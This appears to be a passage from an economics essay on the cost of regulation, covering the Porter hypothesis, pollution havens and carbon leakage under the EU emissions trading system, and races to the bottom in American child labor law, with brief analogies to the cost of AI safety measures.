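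A compliance cost of 1% of sales takes almost a quarter of the profit of a metals firm with a 5% margin. A firm with the same margin in one of the ten highest-cost industries would lose more than half its profit if it had to absorb its compliance costs alone. If its competitors bear them too, prices will rise and buyers will pay most of the cost, as happened with concrete.

Greenstone and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that $21 billion is about 8.8% of the manufacturing sector's average annual profits. This understates the burden on the affected firms, because only some plants bore the cost but the 8.8% is a share of all plants' profits. The polluting plants in failing counties sold about $412 billion of goods a year. If their profit margin was 10%, they earned about $41 billion a year, and the $21 billion was about half of that. Buyers paid part of it through higher prices,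 but the plants still bore a heavy loss.

If computing is most of what a developer spends on each request, the 10% performance tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive is larger than any cost in the table. A company with a 10% margin would lose nearly all its profit if it absorbed the tax.

### The Porter hypothesis

The discussion so far has treated compliance costs as fixed, but firms can learn to meet a standard more cheaply. Michael Porter, a business economist at Harvard, went further in his 1991 essay *America's Green Strategy*, arguing that strict environmental rules raise productivity growth because they force firms to examine closely how they operate. Economists now distinguish a weak form of this claim, in which rules spur innovation, from a strong form, in which the innovation saves or earns enough to more than cover the cost of complying.

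The strong form can hold only if some firms waste money. If competition had already removed all such firms, as Friedman assumed, no firm would need a regulator to make it do something profitable. A mill that wastes $5 a tonne through bad scheduling might notice the problem while its engineers are redesigning the plant around a filter that costs $3 a tonne, and come out $2 a tonne ahead. But those engineers could have worked on something else, and any savings they would have found there are a further cost of the rule.

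Greenstone and his co-authors found a few cases that fit Porter's argument. Pulp and paper mills became more productive under stricter rules, and so did plants under the carbon monoxide rules. But the carbon monoxide gain came almost entirely from oil refineries, and the sulfur dioxide rules lowered refineries' productivity by about as much. Across all polluting industries, regulation clearly reduced productivity. They concluded that the data contradict the claim that environmental rules cost regulated manufacturers nothing or even benefit them.

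Reviews of the wider literature support the weak form and mostly reject the strong one. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) found good evidence that environmental rules lead to new clean technology, but the benefits do not appear large enough to outweigh the costs to the regulated firms. It also found that countries that move first on ambitious rules lose a little trade, employment and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy.

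Cohen and Tubb (2018) pooled 103 studies in a meta-analysis of the Porter hypothesis. The most common result was no statistically significant effect, and positive effects were more likely in studies of whole states or countries than in studies of single plants, firms or industries. A country can gain from a rule that hurts the firms it applies to, for example if the companies that make filters grow, or if efficient new mills replace those that closed. The results for plants and firms are the relevant ones for the owner of an old mill.

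French firms near the threshold innovated less, which seems to contradict even the weak form. But the two kinds of rule create different incentives. A limit on soot gives somebody a reason to invent a cheaper filter. No invention makes a works council much cheaper, and the easiest way for a French firm to save money was to stay at 49 employees. In Carlsmith's terms, the filter is closer to an aiming cost and the works council to a content cost.

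### Whether costs fall with time

A plant's compliance costs do not fall quickly. Among plants in at least their third year of operation, Greenstone and his co-authors found that strict rules reduced productivity by 1.7% in the same year. When they added the effects of the two previous years, the loss was 3.1%. Permits take time to negotiate, and equipment installed in one year still has to be run and maintained later, even if the county has since met the limit. Their method could not follow the effect much further, so it doesn't rule out savings over a decade or more.

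Across the US economy, compliance took up a slowly rising share of firms' wages between 2002 and 2014, according to NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*. The share rose by about 7% on the narrow measure and about 8% on the broad one. This could easily happen even if every individual rule became cheaper to follow, as long as governments kept adding new ones.

A better test for a single rule is to compare its expected cost with its actual cost. For example, to reduce acid rain, Congress in 1990 capped the sulfur dioxide that US power plants could emit and gave them tradable one-ton allowances. A plant could install a scrubber, burn low-sulfur coal, or buy allowances from a plant that had cut its emissions more cheaply. The price of an allowance therefore approximates the cost of removing one more ton. Around the time the law passed, forecasters expected a price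 of several hundred dollars. At the government's annual auctions, the price was $131 in 1993 and about $66 in 1996.

Firms' freedom to choose how they comply explains part of the difference. The county rules that Greenstone and his co-authors studied generally required plants to install specific equipment, so a firm that knew a cheaper way to cut emissions had little opportunity to use it.

Luck explains another part of the savings. Schmalensee and Stavins, in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013), attribute a substantial share of them to the deregulation of American railroads a decade earlier. Cheaper freight allowed power plants in the Midwest to buy low-sulfur coal from Wyoming, and some would have switched without any cap. The allowance price also did not stay low, passing $1,000 in 2005, when power companies were preparing for much tighter limits.

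Cost forecasts for other rules have also tended to be too high. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. These results alone don't show that industry and regulators habitually exaggerate, or that firms always find a cheaper way to comply.

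For ordinary rules from the environmental and workplace safety agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were often accurate, and those that missed were about as likely to be too low as too high. The forecasts were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable allowances, and unexpected innovation seems to have been an important cause. Many of the other rules cost less in total than forecast because they achieved less than expected. Regulators had misjudged how much pollution there was to remove, or firms had not fully complied.

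## When production moves to places with weaker rules

A steel company that doesn't want to pay for a filter can make its steel in a country that doesn't require one. Even if it stays, its customers can switch to a foreign mill that never had to buy a filter. In both cases, mills abroad emit some of the soot that the rule prevents at home. Economists call this shift of harm from regulated to unregulated places *leakage*.

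### The effect and the hypothesis

The *pollution haven effect* occurs when one country tightens its environmental rules and some trade or production shifts to places with weaker rules. The *pollution haven hypothesis* is the much stronger claim that, as countries remove barriers to trade, dirty industries will concentrate wherever the rules are weakest. If American mills lose a few orders because of a $3 filter, that is enough for the effect. For the hypothesis to be true, differences in rules would have to outweigh the other things that decide where companies make steel, such as capital, ore, skilled workers and distance to customers.

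In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) found evidence for the effect and against the pollution haven hypothesis in the same data. They studied net imports (imports minus exports) from Mexico and Canada in about 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. The twenty industries with the highest pollution control costs spent 4.8% of their value added (sales minus the cost of materials) on pollution control, while the twenty with the lowest costs spent 0.12%.

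The United States tended to import clean goods from Mexico and dirty goods from Canada, the reverse of what we would expect if dirty production moved to places with weaker rules, since Mexico's were presumably weaker. The likely reason is that Mexico had cheap labor, while Canada had the natural resources that polluting industries use heavily. Over time, however, the industries whose pollution control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from both countries, although in this simple comparison only the Canadian difference was statistically clear.

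### Why early studies found nothing

For years, most researchers found no effect. A 1995 survey by Adam Jaffe and colleagues concluded that environmental rules had not appreciably changed trade patterns. Many of the early studies compared industries at a single point in time, so they could not separate the effect of the rules from that of other differences between countries, such as Mexico's labor and Canada's forests.

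Trade also distorts the measured cost of the rules. Suppose an industry group contains two equally large industries, one spending 1% of its value added on pollution control and the other 5%, for an average of 3%. A new rule raises these figures to 1.5% and 7.5%. If both industries stay, the average rises to 4.5%. But if the dirtier one closes and its customers buy from abroad, the average falls to 1.5%. A researcher who saw imports rise while average pollution control costs halved might conclude that rules help domestic industry. Something like this seems to have happened in the United States, where manufacturing shifted towards cleaner industries between 1974 and 1994. Levinson and Taylor show that average pollution control costs would have been higher if the mix of industries had not changed since 1974, though they cannot say how much of the shift the rules caused.

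They therefore needed changes in cost that trade had not caused. American states set much of the country's environmental policy, and industries cluster in different states. So they predicted each industry's costs from the incomes of the states where it operated in 1977 and the pollution that other industries produced there. With these predictions, a 1% rise in pollution control costs was associated with about 0.4% more net imports from Mexico and 0.6% more from Canada, compared with 0.2% and 0.4% without them.

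For the average industry, the larger estimates amount to an extra $14 million a year in net imports from Mexico and $79 million from Canada, or roughly a tenth of the growth in trade over the period. The size of the effect is uncertain. The predictors failed a standard statistical check on whether they influence trade only through pollution control costs, but the effect stayed positive in all seven alternative versions the paper lists.

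Averages can also hide the industries that are able to move. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) studied American trade in 382 industries between 1978 and 1992. Across all trade, a 20% rise in an industry's pollution control costs was associated with less than a 1% rise in net imports, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But most of that trade was with other rich countries, whose rules were similar. In trade with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, the effect was about five times as large.

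They then measured how hard it would be for each industry to move, using its shipping costs, the value of its buildings relative to its sales, and how closely its firms clustered. A 10% rise in pollution control costs raised net imports by about 0.4% in the least mobile industries and about 3.2% in the most mobile. The value of the buildings explained most of the difference.

The study also tested the usual explanation for the missing effect, that pollution control costs are too small to matter for most industries. If so, industries with high costs should react more strongly when those costs rise. They reacted less strongly, if anything, and the difference mostly disappeared once the analysis accounted for how easily industries can relocate. Heavy polluters tend to own large plants that are expensive to abandon.

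### Europe's carbon market

The largest test of leakage is the European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS). Since 2005, more than 12,000 power stations and factories have had to hand in a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments cap the total, and plants can trade permits with each other, as American power plants did with sulfur dioxide allowances. When the system began, most of their competitors outside Europe paid nothing for their emissions.

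Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, used records of 4,201 French manufacturers, 252 of them covered by the EU's emissions trading system. The system exempts smaller installations, so they could compare changes in regulated firms with changes in similar unregulated ones. Relative to the unregulated firms, the regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% between 2005 and 2007 and by 16% between 2008 and 2012. Employment barely changed. Value added was 5% lower in the first period and 10% higher in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. These estimates are imprecise, and the first-period data are consistent with a loss of up to about a fifth. The regulated firms did not import more, or buy more carbon-intensive goods from abroad.

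The regulated firms seem to have invested in equipment that burned less fuel. Before the system started, the fuel savings alone did not justify the price of a new furnace. The carbon price made the purchase worthwhile, and afterwards the firms had lower running costs. This explanation resembles the Porter hypothesis, but it doesn't assume that firms were wasting money beforehand.

The system also cost manufacturers little during those years. Permits rose above €30 at first, but they were essentially worthless by the end of 2007, and they cost between €8 and €15 for most of the next five years. Manufacturers received most of their permits free, largely because governments feared that they would leave. At a price of €15, a mill that emits 100,000 tonnes a year and gets 90,000 free permits has to spend €150,000 on permits, instead of €1.5 million without the free ones. If it cuts its emissions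 by 14%, it can sell 4,000 permits for €60,000. It gains €15 for each tonne it cuts, just as it would if it had to buy every permit, but it would save little on permits by moving abroad.

Companies that already own factories on several continents should find it easiest to move production. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tracked where 1,122 multinationals produced their emissions between 2007 and 2014. The EU carbon market covered 261 of them. If carbon prices were driving production out of Europe, Europe's share of those 261 companies' emissions should have fallen relative to the others. It didn't, even in the industries that the European Commission considered most likely to leave. The estimates rule out a leakage rate above 14%, meaning that for every 100 tonnes a company cut in Europe, at most 14 reappeared in its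 factories elsewhere. Permits averaged about €10 in this period, and the data don't cover sales that regulated companies lost to other companies.

### Buyers who switch suppliers

Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, studied the firms that buy regulated goods. They compared French manufacturers' imports of goods that the EU ETS regulates, such as steel, cement, aluminum and glass, with their imports of unregulated goods between 2000 and 2019. Relative to the trend for unregulated goods, the share of regulated goods that came from countries outside the system rose by 4.3 percentage points, from 29.7% to 34%. French firms also became more likely to start buying regulated goods from new countries outside the system. The shift grew as the system became stricter.

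That average gives more weight to firms that import a lot. If every firm counts equally, the outside share started at 8.7% and rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Allowing for different trends in the buyers' industries roughly halved the estimated effect, but it remained statistically significant. The method also assumes that nothing else was shifting purchases of regulated goods to outside suppliers. If Chinese steelmaking had boomed for reasons unrelated to Europe's carbon price, the data would look much the same.

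These results seem to conflict with the other two studies, but the three describe different firms. Suppose a French mill buys a more efficient furnace and keeps its output steady, while a carbon price raises the cost of steel across Europe. A car-door maker outside the EU ETS pays nothing for its own emissions, but its steel now costs more, so it places part of its order in Turkey. The mill has cut its emissions without importing more, and the multinational that owns it has moved no production. The leakage appears only in the car-door maker's records. Of the 62,525 French manufacturers in Coster and colleagues' data for 2004, the EU ETS directly regulated 268. Those regulated firms did not increase their purchases from outside the system, which agrees with Colmer and colleagues' findings.

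But if customers were buying elsewhere, some European supplier must have lost sales, and the French mills' output shows no clear sign of it. There are several possible reasons:

- The French data on output end in 2012, so they miss part of the shift in imports, which kept growing afterwards.
- A small loss spread over many mills would be hard to see in such imprecise estimates.
- The lost sales may have belonged to suppliers in other countries. When Coster and colleagues simulated a carbon price of €100 a tonne, French firms mainly cut their purchases from high-emitting European countries such as Bulgaria and Romania.
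- Comparing regulated with unregulated firms cannot detect a change that affects both groups, such as a general rise in the price of steel. Colmer and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### New plants

Leakage is easier to find in decisions about where to build. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of carbon markets. Forecasting models in 25 of them predicted that, on average, 27 of every 100 tonnes cut under a carbon market would reappear elsewhere, with predictions ranging from a small gain to 90 tonnes. Studies of what firms did afterwards found much less. The combined estimates were close to zero for trade in goods and for shifts within companies, and clearly positive for investment, though the investment estimate rests on only four studies. The review's search ended in May 2024, before Coster and colleagues published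 their results, so its finding on trade may be out of date.

A study cited in a review by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that German companies under the EU ETS invested more abroad, but nearly all of the effect came from a small group that used little capital and could move easily. An Italian study found that regulated firms opened only slightly more foreign subsidiaries but expanded production more in those they had, especially in industries that trade a lot. In *Environmental policy and investment location*, D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025) estimated how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a firm will build there. Firms that use a lot of energy, or cannot easily switch to cleaner fuels, were more likely to put new investment outside the EU ETS. The review describes an earlier version of their paper as finding only a small overall effect.

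### Lead from old batteries

Sometimes the displacement is obvious. In 2009, the United States lowered its limit for lead in the air to a tenth of the previous level. Most of the affected plants recycled car batteries by melting down the lead inside them. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) examines the effects on both sides of the Mexican border. Lead in the air fell sharply near the American plants. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and Mexican recycling plants increased their production compared with similar industries. Babies born within two miles of those plants were then less healthy than babies born slightly farther away. The rule benefited Americans who lived near a recycler, but it moved some of the harm to families in Mexico.

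Earlier research on American trade gives some idea of why this industry moved so readily. Battery recyclers belong to the secondary nonferrous metals group. Levinson and Taylor report that it was one of only nine industry groups whose pollution control costs rose by more than two percentage points of value added between 1977 and 1986. It also had some of the lowest transport costs of any group that Ederington and colleagues examined. A used battery is heavy, but its lead is valuable enough to cover the cost of trucking it to Mexico.

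### What makes an industry likely to move

A mill that makes a million tonnes of steel a year would save $3 million a year by moving to a country where it doesn't need a filter that costs $3 a tonne. If building a similar mill there costs $500 million and the company pays 8% interest, the interest is $40 million a year, so the company stays. Twenty years later the old mill wears out, and the company has to spend $500 million wherever it builds. The $3 million saving can then determine where it builds, unless shipping the steel back costs more than $3 a tonne.

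A rule can therefore close almost no plants, as in US counties that failed to meet clean air limits, and still determine where companies build new ones. This is probably part of why studies covering a few years find little change in output while studies of new investment find some.

Transport costs protect some industries almost completely. Cement and ready-mixed concrete are so heavy relative to their price that producers have to stay near their customers, which helped American concrete plants pass on most of the cost of clean air rules. Electricity has no such protection. Studies reviewed by Chen and colleagues found that when several northeastern American states capped emissions from their power plants, generation from natural gas increased in neighboring states without a cap, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Software is more like electricity than cement. The refund company's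 customers could send their requests to a cheaper system in another country at almost no extra cost. Its data centers would be expensive to move, but its AI model is a file that the company could run on rented computers abroad.

The size of the cost matters too. In the American data, trade shifted more where costs rose more, and in Europe the firms that used the most energy were the most likely to build elsewhere. But a large cost is a weak predictor by itself, because many of the industries with the highest costs are also the hardest to move. Permits in China's pilot carbon markets, which covered only certain regions, cost about $5 a tonne on average, yet regulated firms shifted emissions to sister companies that the pilots didn't cover and invested more in regions without a carbon market.

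## When governments weaken rules to keep firms: child labor laws and later tests

The threat that firms will leave can lead a government to weaken its rules even if no firm leaves. If officials expect mills to move to a neighboring state with weaker rules, they may weaken their own to keep the mills. The weaker rules then apply to every mill in the state, including those that could never have moved, and the neighboring state may weaken its rules in turn. Economists and lawyers call this a *race to the bottom*. The classic example is American child labor law, which reformers, mill owners and the Supreme Court argued over in these terms for half a century.

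### A game between two states

Suppose two states each have cotton mills worth 10 points to their residents in wages and taxes. Each state also has a law that keeps children under 14 out of the mills, and residents value that law at 4 points. If only one state drops its law, mills worth 6 points move there. The table shows each state's total, with State A's points first.

| | State B keeps the law | State B drops the law |
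|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the law** | 14, 14 | 8, 16 |
| **State A drops the law** | 16, 8 | 10, 10 |

State A does better by dropping its law whatever State B does. It gets 16 points instead of 14 if State B keeps its law, and 10 instead of 8 if State B drops it. The same is true of State B, so both drop their laws and get 10 points each, when they could have had 14 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual remedy is a rule that binds both states.

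The outcome depends on how many mills would move. If mills worth only 3 points would move, State A would get 13 points by dropping its law alone, less than the 14 it gets by keeping it, so neither state would loosen its law. A race starts only if the mills that a state could win or lose are worth more to it than the law. Officials have to guess how many mills would move, and mill owners have an incentive to exaggerate the number.

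Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, challenged the race-to-the-bottom argument in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992). He asked why competition between states that sell the right to build a factory is bad if competition between firms that sell widgets is good for society. He also argued that a national pollution standard would not end competition between states, since they could still bid for factories with lower taxes or weaker safety rules.

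He could draw on Oates and Schwab's formal model in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988). Each local government chooses a tax on capital and a standard for environmental quality, and wants more capital because it raises wages. A looser standard brings in factories and raises wages, but the same residents breathe dirtier air. If all residents are workers with the same interests, a majority will vote for no tax on capital and for the standard that is best for society, at which slightly cleaner air would cost residents as much in wages as it is worth to them.

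The result does not hold if governments tax capital. Suppose a mill pays a town $100,000 a year more in taxes than the town spends on serving it. Losing the mill would cost the town that $100,000 on top of any lost wages, so officials may tolerate up to $100,000 of extra soot damage a year to keep it. The result also depends on voters bearing the harm themselves. Children in cotton mills could not vote, and until 1920 most of their mothers couldn't either.

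Engel, another law professor, replied that the case Revesz and others made for efficient competition had little empirical basis. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, a later chapter on Revesz's side of the debate, calls the race-to-the-bottom argument flawed "at least as a general argument" for national minimum standards. This does not rule out races in particular cases, and cotton is the obvious place to look for one.

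### Cotton mills in New England and the South

In 1880, New England had 81% of the country's active cotton spindles (the machines that twist fiber into yarn), and the cotton-growing states of the South had 5%. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wages in Cotton-Goods Manufacturing* (1938).

| Year | New England spindles (millions) | Southern spindles (millions) | New England share | Southern share |
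|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 81% | 5% |
| 1900 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 68% | 22% |
| 1910 | 15.7 | 10.5 | 56% | 37% |
| 1920 | 18.3 | 15.2 | 52% | 43% |
| 1930 | 11.4 | 18.6 | 36% | 59% |
| 1935 | 7.8 | 18.2 | 29% | 68% |

New England's share of the country's cotton industry fell for forty years while its mills were still growing. The population was increasing and each person was buying more cloth, so the South could add mills without the North losing any. After the First World War demand stopped growing, and New England lost more than half of its active spindles in fifteen years. Employment in its cotton mills fell from 209,000 in 1923 to 88,000 in 1935.

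Few New England companies moved south. *The Causes of Deindustrialization* (2002), a history of the industry, found that Southerners founded, managed and financed most of the mills in their region, and that these cheaper competitors drove most New England manufacturers out of business. Some Northern firms opened Southern plants, but only as a defense once the market had changed. Mill owners had threatened Northern legislatures that strict laws would send the mills away. The jobs did disappear, but mainly because Northern mills lost to Southern competitors, not because they moved.

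Southern cotton mills paid less than northern ones and had longer working weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wages and Hours of Labor in Cotton-Goods Manufacturing, 1910 to 1926* (1927) reports that in 1926 a full working week averaged 48.5 hours in Massachusetts mills and 57 hours in Georgia mills. Average hourly pay was 41.3 cents in Massachusetts and 25 cents in Georgia.

Working hours mattered because spindles cost money whether they run or not. In 1923 the average active spindle ran 2,439 hours in New England and 3,505 hours in the South. If a spindle cost $10 a year in taxes, insurance and depreciation, it would cost 0.41 cents per hour of running in New England and 0.29 cents in the South. Massachusetts limited women to 48 hours a week and did not let them work in textile mills in the evening, which made a second shift difficult.

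New Hampshire's mills give a rough idea of how much the hours laws mattered. They averaged 53.8 hours a week in 1926, only an hour less than Alabama's, but paid 42.9 cents an hour against Alabama's 24.2. If short hours had been the main handicap, they should have done well, but the largest, the Amoskeag company in Manchester, closed in 1935. The gap in pay probably hurt New Hampshire's mills much more than the gap in hours, and Southern pay was low more because of the poverty of Southern farms than because of any statute.

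Mills could absorb almost no difference in costs. Most sold unbranded cloth to dealers, and the price of a standard cloth hardly varied from one mill to another. In January 1936, when the government removed a tax on raw cotton that all mills had paid, the price of sheeting immediately dropped by more than four cents a pound, while the mills' margin stayed at 12.7 cents. As in other highly competitive markets, buyers had been paying the shared cost, but a mill with a cost its rivals did not bear could pass on very little of it.

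### State laws and the argument against them

Children were part of the South's cheap labor. About a quarter of Southern cotton mill workers between 1880 and 1910 were under sixteen, according to NC Anchor's *How textile mills worked*. McHugh's *Child Labor in the Postbellum Southern Cotton Textile Industry* describes how mills recruited whole families from poor farms and paid adults so little that families also needed their children's wages. An age limit could therefore cost a mill more than the loss of cheap child workers, because the mill might also have to pay parents more.

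Massachusetts passed its first child labor law in 1836. By 1910, 43 states had set minimum ages or maximum hours for children in factories. The National Child Labor Committee, founded by reformers in 1904, hired investigators, published photographs of working children and lobbied legislatures state by state. Many passed laws, but *Child Labor*, a short history of the campaign, notes that many Southern states resisted.

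The usual argument against child labor limits was competition. In their brief for the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the federal government's lawyers wrote that whenever a state considered limiting child labor, manufacturers objected that they could not compete with mills in a neighboring state that had no such limit. According to the brief, this argument alone, "valid or not," had led legislatures to repeal good laws and repeatedly defeat or postpone new ones.

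The lawyers themselves doubted that children were cheaper to employ. They thought this made little difference, because mill owners believed children were cheaper, told legislators so, and got the laws delayed or relaxed. In the game above, a legislature that expects to lose 6 points' worth of mills will drop its law even if that expectation is wrong.

The most notorious example is Alabama, which limited children under 14 to eight hours of factory work a day in 1887 and repealed the law in the 1890s. Edgar Gardner Murphy, a clergyman who led the campaign for a new law, blamed the repeal on a Massachusetts textile company, which he said had bargained for it when it wanted to build a mill in Alabama. Massachusetts had the oldest child labor law of any state.

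### What Congress tried, and what the courts said

A state could not solve the problem alone, because even if it had banned the sale of cloth made by children elsewhere, its mills would still have competed with that cloth in every other state and in export markets. In 1916 Congress passed the Keating–Owen Act, which banned goods from interstate and foreign trade if they came from a factory that had employed children under 14 in the previous thirty days. The ban also covered goods from factories where children of 14 or 15 worked more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week, or at night. The minimum age for mines and quarries was 16.

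The act took effect in September 1917 and lasted nine months. A father in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued on behalf of his two sons, who worked in a cotton mill, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck the act down by five votes to four. Justice Day, writing for the majority, accepted that Congress could keep lottery tickets and impure food out of interstate trade, because the harm in those cases depended on transport. He reasoned that the cloth itself was harmless and that the children's work was finished before anyone shipped it.

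Day also rejected the argument about competition. He wrote that a state's laws might put its businesses at an economic disadvantage, as when it set minimum wages for women and its neighbors didn't, but that the Constitution had not given Congress "a general authority to equalize such conditions." He noted that every state already had some child labor law, and that North Carolina's barred children under twelve from factories.

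Justice Holmes replied for the four dissenters that states could regulate their internal affairs as they liked, but had no right to send their products across a state line on their own terms. He could not see why Congress could ban interstate trade in strong drink but not in "the product of ruined lives."

Congress then tried a tax, passing a law in 1919 that took 10% of a year's net profits from any factory that employed children below the same ages. The Drexel Furniture Company of North Carolina, which had employed one boy under 14, received a bill for about $6,300 and sued. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922) the justices ruled eight to one that the tax was really a penalty, which Congress was using to regulate something outside its power.

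In 1924 Congress tried the remaining route, proposing a constitutional amendment that would let it limit the labor of people under 18. Ratification required 36 of the 48 states, and only 28 ever approved it. Massachusetts mills already obeyed strict laws and would have gained if Southern mills had to as well, but the state's voters rejected the amendment by about three to one in an advisory referendum that year. Opponents there had campaigned mainly on federal power and parents' authority, which suggests that competition between states was far from the only obstacle to a national rule.

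The cotton industry eventually asked for a national rule itself. In 1933, under the National Industrial Recovery Act, industries could write codes that became binding on all their firms, and the cotton manufacturers wrote the first. It set a minimum age of 16, a 40-hour week for workers, a limit of two 40-hour shifts a week for machines, and minimum pay of $13 a week in the North and $12 in the South. Mill owners wanted to stop overproduction at least as much as they wanted to protect children, and few of them could have cut their machine hours alone. The Supreme Court struck down the system of codes in 1935.

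After earlier federal attempts to limit child labor had failed, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 lasted. It barred goods from interstate trade if their maker had recently employed children under 16, or under 18 in dangerous jobs, and it set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour and a basic week of 44 hours. Congress stated in the act that poor labor conditions were an unfair method of competition, a claim the Supreme Court had refused to accept in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918). In *United States v. Darby* (1941), a case about a Georgia lumber company, the Court unanimously upheld the act and overruled *Hammer*.

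The common standard did little for New England. Its mills had 10.8 million spindles in place in mid-1933, just as the cotton code took effect, and 6.8 million in 1938. Workers in Southern mills that both spun and wove already averaged 35.4 cents an hour in August 1938, well above the new minimum wage. New England's mills had lost to cheaper labor of every age, and the act prevented competition from only the lowest-paid workers.

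### Did competition block the laws?

Every state had a child labor law by 1918, so competition between states did not block these laws altogether. The strict states also kept their laws as the South grew. Massachusetts tightened its limit on hours in 1919, when Southern mills were already running longer weeks at lower pay, and was still enforcing it in 1926.

The case that competition delayed these laws is stronger. Southern limits came later and were weaker, with a minimum age of 12 in North Carolina when 14 was the most common limit nationally. But if the mills were in a prisoner's dilemma, no Southern state should have wanted to act first, and Alabama, North Carolina and South Carolina all passed minimum-age laws in 1903. They competed with each other far more directly than with Massachusetts, so each would have had less to fear from a limit the others were adopting at the same time.

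Mill owners also opposed the laws because they wanted cheap workers whatever neighboring states did, and families wanted the wages. The warning that a state would lose its mills may have been the most respectable way to defend an arrangement that suited both groups anyway. The government's brief is the best contemporary statement that competition caused repeals and delays, but its lawyers were trying to save a federal law and needed to explain why the states could not act on their own.

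Evidence on what the laws achieved makes the argument about competition look even weaker. In *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (1999), Moehling found that laws setting a minimum age of 14 for factory work had little effect on the jobs children took, and contributed little to the long decline in child labor. Using the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910, she compared 13-year-olds, whom such a law covered, with 14-year-olds, whom it didn't. She tested whether the gap in employment between them widened more in states that passed a law than in states without one. This removes the effects of anything that affected both ages or all states, such as rising wages or new machines.

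About 16% of American children aged 10 to 13 had jobs in 1880, and about 3% did in 1930. Much of the decline happened on farms, which the factory laws did not cover. Economic historians mostly attribute it to higher wages for adults, immigrants who took unskilled jobs, and machines that reduced the need for child workers. If a law barely changed whom mills hired, it cannot have cost them much or given them much reason to move.

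Alternatively, the laws Moehling studied may have done little because legislators had weakened them to satisfy the mills, by writing in exemptions or hiring hardly any inspectors. A legislature that feared losing its mills could pass a law to satisfy reformers without funding its enforcement. Parents and employers also lied about children's ages, and a state that did not register births could not prove them wrong. States that combined age limits with compulsory birth registration saw significantly less underage work between 1910 and 1930.

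So competition probably delayed and softened the Southern laws, and gave owners an argument they would have used whether or not it was true. It is impossible to tell from this record how much of the delay competition caused, because nobody can observe what the same legislatures would have done without it.

### Modern tests

The race to the bottom was also a powerful argument for federal environmental law. According to Graham (1998), in *Environmental Protection & the States*, when Congress wrote the main statutes in the early 1970s, many people assumed that states were lenient on pollution to attract business. Those statutes left much of the enforcement to the states, so political scientists can now check whether states enforce them less strictly when their neighbors do.

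David Konisky tested for a race to the bottom in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), using yearly records of how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. In such a race, a state that inspects 50 of every 100 plants would cut back when neighboring states inspect 40, but would do nothing when they inspect 60. Konisky found that states responded in both directions, enforcing more when the states they competed with enforced more and less when those states enforced less.

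Neal Woods's *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (2006) studied surface mining rules and found a pattern closer to a race to the bottom. States adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than that of competing states. Coal may differ from the industries in Konisky's data because mines in neighboring states often sell the same product to the same power plants, and the cost of restoring land is a large part of the price. But a coal seam cannot move, so the state risks losing output rather than the mine itself.

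The international evidence on labor standards fits a race to the bottom better. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati, in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2013), followed 135 countries over 18 years from 1985. When labor standards fell in other countries, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for labor practices, meaning how well governments actually protected workers' rights, than for labor laws. This matches the American South, where the law remained in place but there were no inspectors to enforce it. The link was also strongest among countries whose standards were already weak.

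William Olney's *A Race to the Bottom?* (2013) supports both halves of the theory with evidence on dismissal protections in mostly rich countries. Foreign investment rose when a country loosened these protections, and the effect was larger for the kinds of investment that can move most easily. Countries also loosened their rules in response to loosening elsewhere. Employers face the cost of employment protection in every hiring decision, so governments are more likely to compete over it than over most other rules.

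Studies of this kind share the weakness that governments in the same region face the same recessions and read the same economists, so their rules can move together even if they aren't competing for firms. Konisky's comparison of upward and downward responses guards against this better than a simple correlation does. A government that loosens dismissal rules may also believe that they harm workers, so calling the result the "bottom" assumes that looser rules are worse for workers.

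### Standards that rise with trade

Trade can also spread strict rules. In 1970 Congress let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Manufacturers built cleaner cars to keep selling there, and in 1990 Congress raised the national limits to California's level. David Vogel, a political scientist, named this the *California effect* in *Trading Up* (1995). Companies that already meet a strict standard have less reason to oppose its spread and some reason to support it, since wider adoption burdens competitors that don't yet meet it.

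Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, described a more sweeping version in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that companies often apply European Union rules to their whole global business, without any treaty or foreign law, if five conditions hold:

- The EU's market is too large to give up.
- The EU has officials able to write and enforce detailed rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
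- The rules protect people who cannot move away, such as consumers, and not capital, which can.
- Making one version for the whole world is cheaper than making several.

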